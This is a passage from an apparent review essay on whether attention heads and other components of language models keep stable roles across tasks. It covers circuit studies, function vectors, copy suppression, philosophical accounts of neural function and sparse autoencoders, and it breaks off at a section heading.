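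The inhibition heads were still active in Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one, and slightly hurt the model's performance. Merullo and colleagues then made three inhibition heads attend only to the two wrong colours, and did the same with one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the John-and-Mary circuit.

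The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so this isn't a usable repair. But it shows that the inhibition heads' output affected the mover heads in much the same way in both tasks, even though what the inhibition heads responded to had changed.

The circuits overlap heavily partly because Merullo and colleagues chose two tasks that they expected to need similar steps. They point out that GPT-2 small's published circuit for a "greater than" task shares essentially no heads with its John-and-Mary circuit.

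Heads can also keep their roles on prompts where the published explanation predicts that they will fail. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the John-and-Mary circuit on two kinds of altered prompt that its supposed algorithm can't solve. Most of the heads behaved almost exactly as before, and the circuit on its own did much better than the full model. The model's other components must therefore have lowered its performance on these prompts, so the heads' stability was a poor guide to how the full model would behave.

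### Function vectors

Merullo and colleagues changed the task by changing the prompt, which also changes the words that every head processes. A different technique changes the task inside the network. It relies on function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted from prompts that demonstrate a task through examples, such as pairs of opposites:

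1. Average each head's output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate task t.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate anything.
3. In the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this effect over all the tasks, and call the heads with the largest effects A.

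The function vector for task t is then the sum of these heads' average outputs:

v_t = Σ (average output of h on task t), summed over the heads h in A

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, A contained ten heads. Adding v_t to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompts contained no examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt asked what a word means, GPT-J gave its opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

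*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) introduced a method closely related to function vectors at about the same time. A task vector comes from the whole residual stream at the last token of the demonstration, so the method doesn't require selecting heads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that the two methods extract similar representations, but its attempts to use function vectors without examples in the Gemma 3 models failed.

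The ten heads in A keep the same general role across tasks, carrying information about the task, but their output differs between tasks such as translation and finding opposites. The way researchers choose these heads can hide some of this variation. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), for example, scores each head by its average effect over 37 tasks, so a head that helps with most of them and hinders a few can still get a high score.

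### The same facts under different instructions

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept the information in the prompt fixed and changed only what the model had to do with it. Each prompt states whether each of the arrows A→B, B→C and A→C is present. Under one instruction, "compose path", the model must determine whether A→B and B→C are both present, and under another, "read direct edge", whether A→C is present. If A→B and B→C are present but A→C is absent, the correct answer is yes for "compose path" and no for "read direct edge".

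They studied five open-weight models from four families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each, they chose three attention heads at increasing depth, H1, H2 and H3, and one later point in the residual stream. The influence of site i on a later site j is

I_ij = (z_j⁺ − z_j⁻) / 2δ, with δ = 2

Here z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are the values at site j after the experimenter pushes site i two standard deviations up and down, respectively. The experimenter pushes and measures along fixed directions in which the two instructions produce different activations. Everything between the sites can change in response, so I_ij includes indirect effects.

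The importance of site i is

P_i = m − m_i

where m is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and m_i is the same difference after the experimenter replaces the activation at site i with its average. Influence measures what a component does to other components, and importance measures what it does for the answer.

Influence changed with the instruction in all five models. In the smallest, Falcon-H1-1.5B, the same push to H1 had these effects:

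| Influence of H1 on | Compose path | Read direct edge |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| Later residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

Mohapatra and Bassett also compared how much influence and importance changed overall in the other four models. They treated the six influence values as one vector and the four importance values as another, and measured how far each vector rotated between tasks. The influence vector rotated further than the importance vector in all four models. The difference was 30° in Gemma-2-9B, 14° in Llama-3.1-8B, 12° in Qwen3-14B and 0.8° in Falcon-H1-7B.

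These angles are poor evidence that influence changes more than importance. The later residual stream has much larger importance than any of the heads and accounts for at least 97.8% of the importance vector's squared length, so the vector can hardly rotate whatever the heads do. With that site left out, importance rotated further in two models and influence in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically clear. In Gemma, influence among the three heads rotated by only 0.48°. (An angle ignores changes in overall strength, so the heads' effects could still have grown or shrunk together.)

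### Switching the task inside the network

The more striking experiment used two simpler instructions, one asking whether the arrow in fact 1 is present and the other asking the same about fact 2. Mohapatra and Bassett computed the average difference in the residual stream between the two instructions and added it partway through the network while the prompt still asked about fact 1. This difference is a task vector built from instructions instead of examples. They computed it from prompts where both facts required the same answer, so that it would carry information about the question rather than a particular answer.

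In both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the edit was run in both directions. It switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers and preserved it on all 512 where they required the same one. Random edits of matching size never changed the answer.

The edit also changed what the heads responded to. To measure a head's response to a fact, Mohapatra and Bassett compared its output on pairs of prompts that differed only in that fact and averaged the squared difference. The table gives these values before and after the edit, which left the written question about fact 1 unchanged. The last column is the change in fact 2's share of the head's total response to the three facts in the prompt.

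| Head | Response to fact 1 | Response to fact 2 | Change in fact 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 | +78.9 points |
| Gemma H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 | +97.1 points |
| Qwen H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 | +68.7 points |
| Qwen H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 | +91.8 points |

The heads were about as responsive as before, but to a different fact. One could also describe H3's role more abstractly, as responding to whichever fact the task requires, and under that description its role would be stable.

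Many other late heads behaved like H2 and H3. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean a shift towards the newly requested fact, the median head in the last nine layers scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. Perhaps the network selects the relevant fact earlier and most later heads simply receive the result.

The results of restoring single heads fit that interpretation. Mohapatra and Bassett kept the edit but restored either H2 or H3 to its unedited output. The edit had moved the answer by about 18 logits in Gemma and 48 in Qwen, and restoring one head reversed between 0.6% and 1.6% of that shift. So neither head's change in role contributed much by itself to the change in the answer. Other heads probably carry the same information, and later components may also compensate for the restored head.

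Interventions on the residual stream had much larger effects. In a related experiment with the original two instructions, the researchers changed the activations for one arrow as if the prompt had stated the opposite. This moved the answer far more when the question depended on that arrow. Restoring the residual stream at a later layer, over the last part of the prompt, removed roughly half of the difference in effect between relevant and irrelevant questions in Gemma and about 97% of it in Qwen.

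### Predicting one head from another

The edit also changed the second part of a component's role, its effect on later components. The pattern of influence among the four sites moved close to the pattern the models have when the written question is actually about the other fact. The squared distance between the two patterns fell by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen.

Mohapatra and Bassett tested whether knowing the current task helps to predict what H2 will do to H3. For each prompt, they pushed H2 back and forth along two directions and recorded the resulting differences in its output, a₁ and a₂, and in H3's output, b₁ and b₂. These give a response map:

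M = ½ (b₁a₁ᵀ/‖a₁‖² + b₂a₂ᵀ/‖a₂‖²)

The matrix M predicts the change in H3 from a change in H2. Each prompt had two such matrices, one from before the edit and one from after it. The researchers then replaced H2's output with its output on a prompt that differed in one fact, and predicted the effect on H3. Using the matrix for the current condition (before or after the edit) instead of the average of the two reduced the mean squared error by 53.6% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen.

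Compared with predicting that H3 won't change, the matching map removed 82% of the error in Gemma but only 19% in Qwen. Neither of Qwen's maps predicted H3 well, so the small gain in Qwen is little evidence that H2 affects H3 in the same way in both conditions. The maps also come from the same prompt they are tested on, so we don't know whether they would work on a new prompt, which they would need to do to be useful for forecasting.

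The other facts in the prompt can matter as well as the instruction. The researchers asked versions of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on these graph tasks whether two particular arrows were both present. If one arrow is absent, the answer is no regardless of the other. The researchers gave H2 the same push when the targeted arrow could affect the answer and when it could not. H3's squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the arrow could affect the answer. In Gemma, however, this held for only one of the two arrows. For the other, the effect was slightly reversed after subtracting the results of control pushes.

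### Heads that help with one task and hinder another

Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied whether heads that carry information about a task support the right answer. (This is not the Wang who led the John-and-Mary study.) Each prompt shows four pairs of numbers that a hidden rule has labelled A or B, followed by a fifth pair for the model to label. In the "hierarchical" family of rules, one rule labels a pair A if its sum is above 7. In the "modular" family, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

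Wang changed the rule behind the examples, kept the fifth pair the same, and measured how much of the resulting change in the answer passed directly from each head to the output. Wang called a head a writer if it accounted for at least 5% of the change in the right direction, and a canceller if it pushed at least 5% in the wrong direction. Across both families and three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified on both families.

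These labels predicted how removing the heads would affect performance on new prompts. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. In the smallest model on hierarchical rules, removing the writers lowered the correct label's log-probability advantage by 0.25, while removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both left it almost unchanged, so an experimenter who only removed all these heads together would have concluded that they did nothing.

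But the models could barely do these tasks, choosing the right one of two labels only 55% to 61% of the time. On modular rules, replacing the writers with their average output even raised accuracy in all three models. If the rules and number pairs were equally common, always giving the more frequent label would be right about 71% of the time, so a model might improve just by relying less on the examples. The average log-probabilities, which moved in the expected direction in every case, are better evidence for the two roles than accuracy is.

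Both groups kept their roles when Wang identified them on one family of rules and removed them on the other. Wang then tried the groups from the smallest model on two vocabulary tasks, naming a country's capital and giving a word's opposite. The writers still supported the right answer on both tasks, and the cancellers still opposed it on capitals. But on opposites, removing the six cancellers identified on the hierarchical task lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so they seemed to support it there.

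The three cancellers from the modular task are all among those six. Removing only these three had almost no effect on opposites (+0.03), so the support must come from the other three heads, or from an interaction that appears only when all six are removed. One of the three, the strongest canceller on the number tasks, did support opposites when Wang tested it alone, but by only 0.07. The label "canceller" therefore covers heads that behave alike on number rules but not on vocabulary.

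The reversal is also less certain than the stability across rule families, because the scoring method changed along with the task. Wang compared the right label with the wrong one on the number tasks, but measured only the right answer's logit on the vocabulary tasks. An ablation that lowered every word's logit by the same amount would look like a loss of support, even though it would not change any probabilities.

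### A shared core beneath task-specific heads

A search for the attention heads behind one behaviour may return a different list for each task. The tasks may use different heads, but the lists can also differ because many heads could produce the behaviour and the search returns only some of them.

The clearest case is contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to give higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Llama See, Llama Do*). If the prompt mentions Asia and then asks which continent Greece is on, "Asia" becomes a more likely answer. A random word in the prompt, such as "Promotion", also becomes more likely. Unlike an induction head's copying, entrainment doesn't require the text before the word to repeat. Niu and colleagues attached a trainable on-off switch to every head and searched for small sets of heads that reduce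 the effect when switched off. These sets contained 3% to 10% of the heads and differed between relations, such as a country and its capital or a fruit and its colour.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, asked whether these sets are really separate. They used 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B and put a true but irrelevant fact before each question. For example, a sentence about Tokyo being the capital of Japan can make the model favour Tokyo as the capital of China. If M is the logit of the right answer minus that of the distracting one, the recovery from ablating a set of heads is

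R = (M with distraction and ablation − M with distraction) / (M without distraction − M with distraction)

R is 0 if the ablation doesn't help, and 1 if it exactly undoes the distraction.

Heads found on one relation worked best on that relation. Compared with the average set of heads for each target relation, their recovery was 0.51 higher on the same relation, 0.07 higher on relations of the same general kind and 0.05 lower on other kinds. But a single set of 80 heads, found by searching on all the relations together, had an average recovery of 1.46, slightly better than the 1.40 for sets found on the relation being tested. It shared an average of 33 heads with each of those sets, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Heads that few of the searches found had a recovery of only 0.08.

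Ablating the shared heads also hardly affected how well the model completed facts when there was no distraction, while ablating the sets found on single relations did more harm on average. A search on one relation can't easily distinguish heads that cause the distraction from heads that the model needs for that relation.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, used another method and found a similar core of attention heads shared across relations. They searched for heads separately for each of 16 relations and kept those that at least half of the searches selected. Switching off these heads, which made up 2% to 4% of the total, made the models less likely to repeat whole sentences and did not hurt their performance.

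Removing the same heads helps across many relations, which is evidence that these heads are important. These results don't show that the heads respond to the same thing each time, or affect later components in the same way. Recovery above 1 means that ablation leaves the model favouring the right answer over the distracting one by a larger margin than before the distraction, so the heads may do something besides cause the distraction.

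### Which changes of context matter

The amount of text that changes poorly predicts how much a component's role will change. Mohapatra and Bassett changed the equivalent of one digit in the question, and head H3 then responded almost entirely to a different fact. Zheng and Shi replaced capitals with colours, materials and animals, and ablating the same heads still helped. The results seem to differ because the digit determined which information the answer depended on, while the change of relation left the same source of error in place. The comparison is rough because the first study measured what heads respond to and the second measured the effect of ablating them.

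When tasks share an answer format, a component's role can look more stable than it is. Both of Han-yu Wang's families of rules had A or B as the answer, so the heads might have kept a role in choosing between two letters rather than in working out rules. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own comparison, where symbolic and ordinary-language tasks both required a yes or no. The shared heads could have been combining evidence or just producing the answer. The paper concludes that researchers should presume neither reuse nor failure in a new setting.

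Changing only the format of a problem has had mixed effects. For arithmetic, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found a small core of neurons shared by symbols, word problems and computer code, while less important neurons were more specific to one format. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found that how strongly a problem engages the circuit from one format helps predict whether the model will solve it in another. The correlations were modest (roughly 0.3 to 0.5), so much of the variation in accuracy had other causes.

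Function vectors depend more on format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the vectors for the same concepts across different types of question, and in Llama-3.1-70B they clustered by question type instead of by concept. Vectors from a different set of heads, chosen because their activity tracked the concept, were much less sensitive to format. So the heads that most strongly cause a model to perform a task are not necessarily the ones that represent it consistently across formats. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that a model relies on partly different heads for the same task depending on whether the prompt gives written instructions or examples.

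A head's role can change even within one answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that the set of heads fetching information from earlier in the prompt fluctuates from one generated token to the next. Ablating the heads active at a given step severely damaged performance, and heads chosen for their average activity could not replace them. A label such as "retrieval head" that is based on an average over many tokens may therefore be wrong at the step a researcher wants to explain.

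It may be possible to predict which heads depend most on context. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) split each head's output into the part predicted by its average behaviour on the tokens involved and the deviation from that prediction. Early in the training of Pythia models, they could replace every head with its average without making the model worse at predicting text, but this stopped working around the time induction heads appeared. In trained models, many known in-context-learning heads ranked near the top by deviation, and summing the deviations of the highest-ranked heads on a task gave a working function vector. Future work could test whether these are also the heads whose roles change most between tasks.

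## Can a component whose role changes be given one stable description?

When Mohapatra and Bassett switched the task inside Gemma-2-9B, head H3 stopped responding to fact 1 and responded to fact 2 instead. We could say that H3 has two roles, or that it has one broader role, responding to whichever fact the task requires. Philosophers of neuroscience face the same choice with brain regions, many of which also respond differently in different tasks.

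### One function per part

A common example is MT, a small area of the visual cortex. Textbooks say it represents motion, because its neurons respond to particular directions and speeds. But in an essay for the philosophy blog iCog, Daniel Burnston points out that over 93% of its cells also represent an object's rough distance, and that many do so when nothing is moving. The same cells often respond to both motion and depth, so we can't simply divide MT into a part for each.

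Burnston calls the view that each part has exactly one function absolutism. An absolutist can try to accommodate MT by describing its function more abstractly, for example as one type of computation performed on whatever information it receives. Burnston replies that no single computational model covers everything MT does. The descriptions general enough to cover it apply to virtually every brain area, so they don't distinguish MT from its neighbours.

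The broader description of H3 has a milder form of this problem. It is true of H3 on both tasks, but it hardly distinguishes H3 from most of Gemma's other late heads, which shifted in the same way. At the extreme, "moves information between positions" is true of every attention head on every prompt.

### Functions that depend on context

Contextualists such as Burnston accept that a part's function can change, and index each function to the contexts in which the part performs it. On this view, the visual area MT represents motion in one range of contexts, rough distance in another, and the tilt and slant of surfaces in a third. New experiments may add to this list, but it can still distinguish brain areas. V4, another visual area, also represents fine depth, but unlike MT, it can represent curves that bulge towards the viewer.

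Burnston proposes a "minimal hypothesis" to address the worry that an open list gives no guidance about new contexts. Researchers first assume that an area does in a new context something it is already known to do. Experiments may then confirm this, show that the area does nothing there, or reveal a new function to add to the list. These outcomes cover every possibility, so no result could refute the list as a whole. Burnston accepts this and wants the list to guide research rather than supply laws.

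De Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, take contextualism further. They review several kinds of evidence against stable mappings between brain parts and functions. In one study, people searched videos for either vehicles or humans, and the responses of almost every region of the cortex shifted with the target. Many neuroscientists accept that a region contributes to different behaviours but still expect it to perform one fixed computation, a view De Wit and Matheson call weak contextualism. They defend a strong version, on which the computation can also change, so that a region might add its inputs in one task and multiply them in another. A region's boundaries can also depend on the task. In a 2020 study they cite, the borders between functional regions moved reproducibly as participants switched between conditions.

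They also argue that no description, however abstract, can restore a stable mapping, because it might fail on one of the infinitely many behaviours that nobody has studied. That seems too strong, since the same reasoning would count against any generalisation from a sample. It shows only that we can't be certain that a description is stable. Interpretability researchers are also better placed than neuroscientists here, because they can read a network's weights and work out how a head would treat untried inputs.

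### Having a function without performing it

Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, defends a middle position based on the distinction in linguistics between competence and performance. People can be competent in a language even when they make mistakes, and a brain part can similarly have a function without performing it. When a monkey looks at a still scene, the visual area MT can't signal motion, but it keeps the capacity to do so. MT can therefore have both functions, signalling motion and signalling depth, in every context, while the context determines which one it performs.

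Burnston had anticipated this argument and objected that we want to know what MT contributes to behaviour, and that contribution does vary. Barack replies that explanations in neuroscience are usually generalisations, which have to allow for occasions when a part fails to do its job.

A component is harder to describe in one stable way when its functions are opposites. In an experiment on rats, some sites in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, promoted eating and drinking in a quiet, home-like enclosure but fearful behaviour in a noisy one. If such a site has both functions in every context, it seems to have the function of producing both desire and its opposite.

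Barack's solution is to separate the context a part is in (the part-context) from the context in which it would perform the function (the function-context). A truck's piston normally compresses fuel and air, but when the engine brake is on, it compresses air to slow the truck down. While the truck accelerates, the piston still has the function of compressing air during braking. Here accelerating is the part-context and braking is the function-context. Similarly, a site in a rat's brain has the function of producing desire in quiet surroundings even while the rat is somewhere noisy. The site would lose that function only if something, such as an injury, removed the capacity.

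This kind of stability is almost guaranteed in a trained network. A head's weights don't change between prompts, so it always has the capacity to do whatever it does on any prompt. The description "desire in quiet surroundings, dread in noisy ones" also has much the same content as two entries in Burnston's list.

Barack's distinction is more useful when the network itself changes. The backup heads in GPT-2 small start moving names as soon as an experimenter ablates the name movers, so they had the competence before they performed the function. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes a head that at first lacked the competence. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-160M chose the right name on the John-and-Mary task only 32% of the time, which is worse than chance. In the finished model, the head that does most to favour the right name does so by lowering the score of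 the repeated one. The share of this head's attention on the second "John" rose from less than 1% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000.

Dahiya and Blondin then copied the head's final weights into the early network and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose to 69%, and the logit difference moved 35% of the way to its final value. So the rest of the early network could already support much of the head's later role, but the head didn't yet have the weights to perform it.

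### Functions that belong to networks

Some philosophers deny that parts of the brain have functions at all, because the brain is too complex and its parts interact too much. Others think that parts have functions only as members of a network. Barack discusses neurons in the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, that help direct both the eyes and visual attention, depending on which other areas they are working with. He thinks the neurons can keep both competences when their role changes, but would lose the competence to direct the eyes if joining the attention network cut their connection to the nerves that control the eyes. We should therefore state a part's competence relative to a network.

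Research on language models gives this emphasis some support. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the John-and-Mary circuit through training and across model sizes. Its overall algorithm stayed the same even when individual heads changed, so a description of the algorithm could remain accurate after a list of the heads no longer was.

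Individual heads can still have functions. An explanation of how the circuit works has to mention what its heads do at a given time. One head in GPT-2 small also has a well-supported description that holds far beyond any single circuit.

### Copy suppression

The first strategy for describing a component whose role changes is to look for a more general role behind several narrow ones. In the John-and-Mary circuit, Wang and colleagues called some heads "negative name movers" because they lower the score of the right name. *Copy Suppression*, by Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and colleagues, examined one of these, head 10.7, on ordinary text. They concluded that its main role has nothing to do with names in particular:

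1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text.
2. The head attends to that earlier appearance.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again, and head 10.7 lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the John-and-Mary task, the name movers predict "Mary", and the head lowers the score of "Mary". On repeated sequences of random tokens, it lowers the score of the token that induction heads would promote. Head 10.7 scored highest of all the model's heads on both the John-and-Mary and repeated-sequence tests.

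Some of the evidence comes directly from the weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 95.7%, when the model predicts the token, the head attends to it more than to any other. These calculations use simplified inputs that each contain information about only one token. Many of the exceptions are words such as "of" and "the". The head also suppresses related forms, such as "prison" when the text contains "prisons".

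To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. At each position, they kept its response only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly. From that response, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own score. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model:

effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression kept) / D(head ablated)

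D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) from the intact model's predictions. The result was 76.9%.

The same procedure explained more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a figure of 50% would not have been impressive. The figure also depends on the measure. Copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's average effect on the model's prediction error, but only 45% when increases and decreases in error could not cancel out. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the head's attention from the predicted tokens alone, they recovered only 25% of its effect, and 61% after adjustments. They acknowledge that they can't explain precisely when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

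One role can produce opposite effects. Suppose earlier layers give a token from the prompt a score of s, and a head subtracts half of that score. The last column shows how this changes the right answer's lead over its closest rival.

| Prompt | Token that earlier layers predict | s | Change in the right answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | The right answer | 4 | −2 |
| A false statement, then a question about it | The wrong answer | 6 | +3 |
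| A true statement, then a question about it | The right answer | 6 | −3 |

Someone who studied only the first kind of prompt might say that the head opposes right answers, and someone who studied only the second might say that it supports facts. The general description covers both kinds of prompt and also predicts the third result, which contradicts the claim that the head supports facts.

### Testing the general role

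Ortu and colleagues (2024) later ran much the same test on head 10.7 in *Competition of Mechanisms*. They prompted GPT-2 small with a false statement, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, followed by the beginning of the same sentence. The model usually repeated the falsehood. Head 10.7 and another negative name mover, head 11.10, together accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' contribution in favour of the true answer. Ablating both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. They said that the two heads support the "factual mechanism".

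A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), confirmed that such heads favour the fact by lowering the score of the false answer rather than by directly promoting the true one. This is consistent with copy suppression, but also with a head that suppresses only falsehoods.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, distinguished between these two possibilities by putting a true statement in the prompt. Strengthening the heads should then do little harm if they suppress only falsehoods, but should make the true answer less likely if they suppress copying in general. When the statement was false, multiplying the heads' attention to the stated answer by five or ten raised the share of true answers from about 4% to between 50% and 53%. When the statement was true, the same changes reduced that share to below 90% and below 70%,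 respectively. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% with the tenfold increase, mostly because it answered with words such as "the" and "also". Some of the decline may occur because a tenfold increase in attention is so far from normal, but performance already declined at smaller increases, as copy suppression predicts.

The same study found that the effects of these heads depend on the type of answer. In GPT-2 small, the main heads' effects varied in size between categories but kept the same direction. In Pythia-6.9B, two heads favoured the stated answer in some categories and the fact in others. Their average effects were close to zero, so a search across the whole dataset could easily have missed them. Copy suppression therefore describes well what head 10.7 tends to do, but predicting how strongly it will do it also requires taking the subject matter into account.

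McDougall and colleagues suggested that such heads might develop to correct crude copying by other heads, and proposed testing this on models saved during training. Dahiya and Blondin found that in Pythia, copying of the repeated name was indeed already harming performance before suppression became strong. However, they could not tell whether copying causes suppression to develop or the training data simply favour that order. They also didn't show that their heads, like head 10.7, suppress whatever earlier layers predict.

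### When is a conditional description more than a list?

The second strategy is to accept that a component has several roles and describe when it has each one. This conditional description maps each context to a role. It can be informative, or it can simply list what researchers have already seen.

Suppose an invented head has the following effects on the score of a repeated word:

| Context | Formatted as a list? | Effect |
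|---|---|---|
| Recipe | yes | +2 |
| Invoice | yes | +2 |
| Novel | no | −1 |
| Letter | no | −1 |

One description lists these four contexts and their effects. Another gives the rule that the effect is +2 in text formatted as a list and −1 elsewhere. Both fit the data perfectly. To distinguish them, we need to try contexts that we didn't use to write either description, such as a packing list and a speech. The first description doesn't cover these, while the rule predicts +2 for the packing list and −1 for the speech.

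If the measured effects are +1.8 for the packing list and −0.9 for the speech, the rule's squared errors add up to 0.05. A description that ignores context and always predicts +0.5, the average of the first four effects, would have a total squared error of 3.65, so the rule removes 99% of that error. But if the effects are −1 for the packing list and +2 for the speech, the rule's total is 18, compared with 4.5 for the average. In that case, list formatting was only a coincidental feature of the first four contexts.

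We can call this the held-out-context test. The new contexts have to differ in kind from the old ones, because more recipes and invoices would not show whether the rule extends any further. We also have to be able to recognise the condition without first measuring what the head does. "It copies in copying contexts" would always be true, but we couldn't use it to predict what the head will do in a new context. The same test applies to descriptions of a general role. "Moves information between positions" is not useful because it doesn't predict any particular effect.

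Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, give a good example of an informative condition. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, which might look redundant. After examining ordinary text, Kissane and colleagues suspected that head 5.1 acts mainly when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage, while head 5.5 needs only one. They tested this on sequences of random tokens. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would predict rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 when the match reached two tokens. Head 5.5's average was already about 0.7 with a one-token match.

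They also took real passages with a longer match and changed a token so that the match was only one token long. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43. The condition is easy to check in any text and predicts when the two heads will behave differently.

Adding a condition can also correct a label that seemed to cover every case. Kissane and colleagues found that one of the S-inhibition heads doesn't always inhibit. Its effect on attention to the name after "and" depends on the order of the names. When John was the repeated name, the head reduced attention to "John" in "Mary and John" but increased attention to "Mary" in "John and Mary".

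Kissane and colleagues tested whether the word "and" matters by replacing the outputs of the two earlier layers that contain induction heads. The replacements came from prompts that had different names and extra words but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of the logit difference that depends on those outputs. When the replacement prompts only changed "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43%.

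Other conditional descriptions have done less well on this test or haven't been tested this way. Han-yu Wang's label "canceller" carried over from one family of number rules to another, but not to opposites. Mohapatra and Bassett's response maps predicted H3 better when they matched the current task, but each map was tested on the same prompt that produced it.

So far, the only description of head 10.2 in GPT-2 small is a list of roles. It copies digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and it helps complete web addresses with plausible strings of characters. Kissane and colleagues built a dataset for each task. In both, ablating head 10.2 harmed the model's predictions more than ablating any other head in its layer. This is good evidence that the head has both roles, but it doesn't let us predict what the head will do with a telephone number or a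 line of code.

Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two tasks. They inspected only the ten most prominent patterns for each head, so a head that appeared to have a single role may have others. Some of the multi-task heads may have a general role, like copy suppression, or a simple condition that separates their roles. For others, the whole head may be the wrong unit to describe.

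## Do better-chosen units have more stable roles?

Attention heads and neurons may seem to change roles because they are the wrong units to describe. Engineers fix the number and size of both before training, and nothing guarantees that training will give each one a single role. If the roles belong to smaller parts spread across heads and neurons, descriptions of those parts might be much more stable. Researchers have looked for such parts in both the activations and the weights of networks.

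### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. As Williams and colleagues describe it, a network represents features as almost perpendicular directions in activation space, which lets a layer hold more features than it has neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.50 | 0.87 |
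| C | −0.50 | −0.87 |

We measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each neuron's value by the feature's entry for that neuron, adding the results and treating negative totals as zero. If only A is present, the totals for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so we detect A alone. If A and B are both present, the neurons' values are 0.5 and 0.87, and A and B each get a total of 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only if few features are active at once. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many more directions with less interference.

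Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so it looks polysemantic even though each direction represents only one feature. If real networks work this way, we should describe directions instead of neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such directions from another network's activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define its two parts, and the loss that training minimises, as follows:

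encoder: f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

Here x is the vector of activations, and f has one entry for each feature in the SAE's "dictionary", which usually has many more entries than x. The function σ sets most of the entries in f to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x, made by adding up the directions of the active features. The loss penalises reconstruction errors and, through S, the use of many features at once, with λ setting the balance between the two. In the original ReLU version, S is the sum of the entries in f. The newer TopK version keeps only the k largest entries, so it needs no penalty.

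The toy layer shows why sparsity helps. When only B is present, the activations are (−0.50, 0.87). A dictionary that contains B's direction can rebuild them with one feature of strength 1, so S = 1. A dictionary with the neuron-aligned directions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) can also rebuild them perfectly, but it needs strengths of 0.50 and 0.87, so S = 1.37 and the penalty favours the first dictionary.

A feature's encoder weights determine what it responds to, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the network's activations. But its functional role also includes its effect on later computation, which this loss does not measure.

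### Is there one right dictionary?

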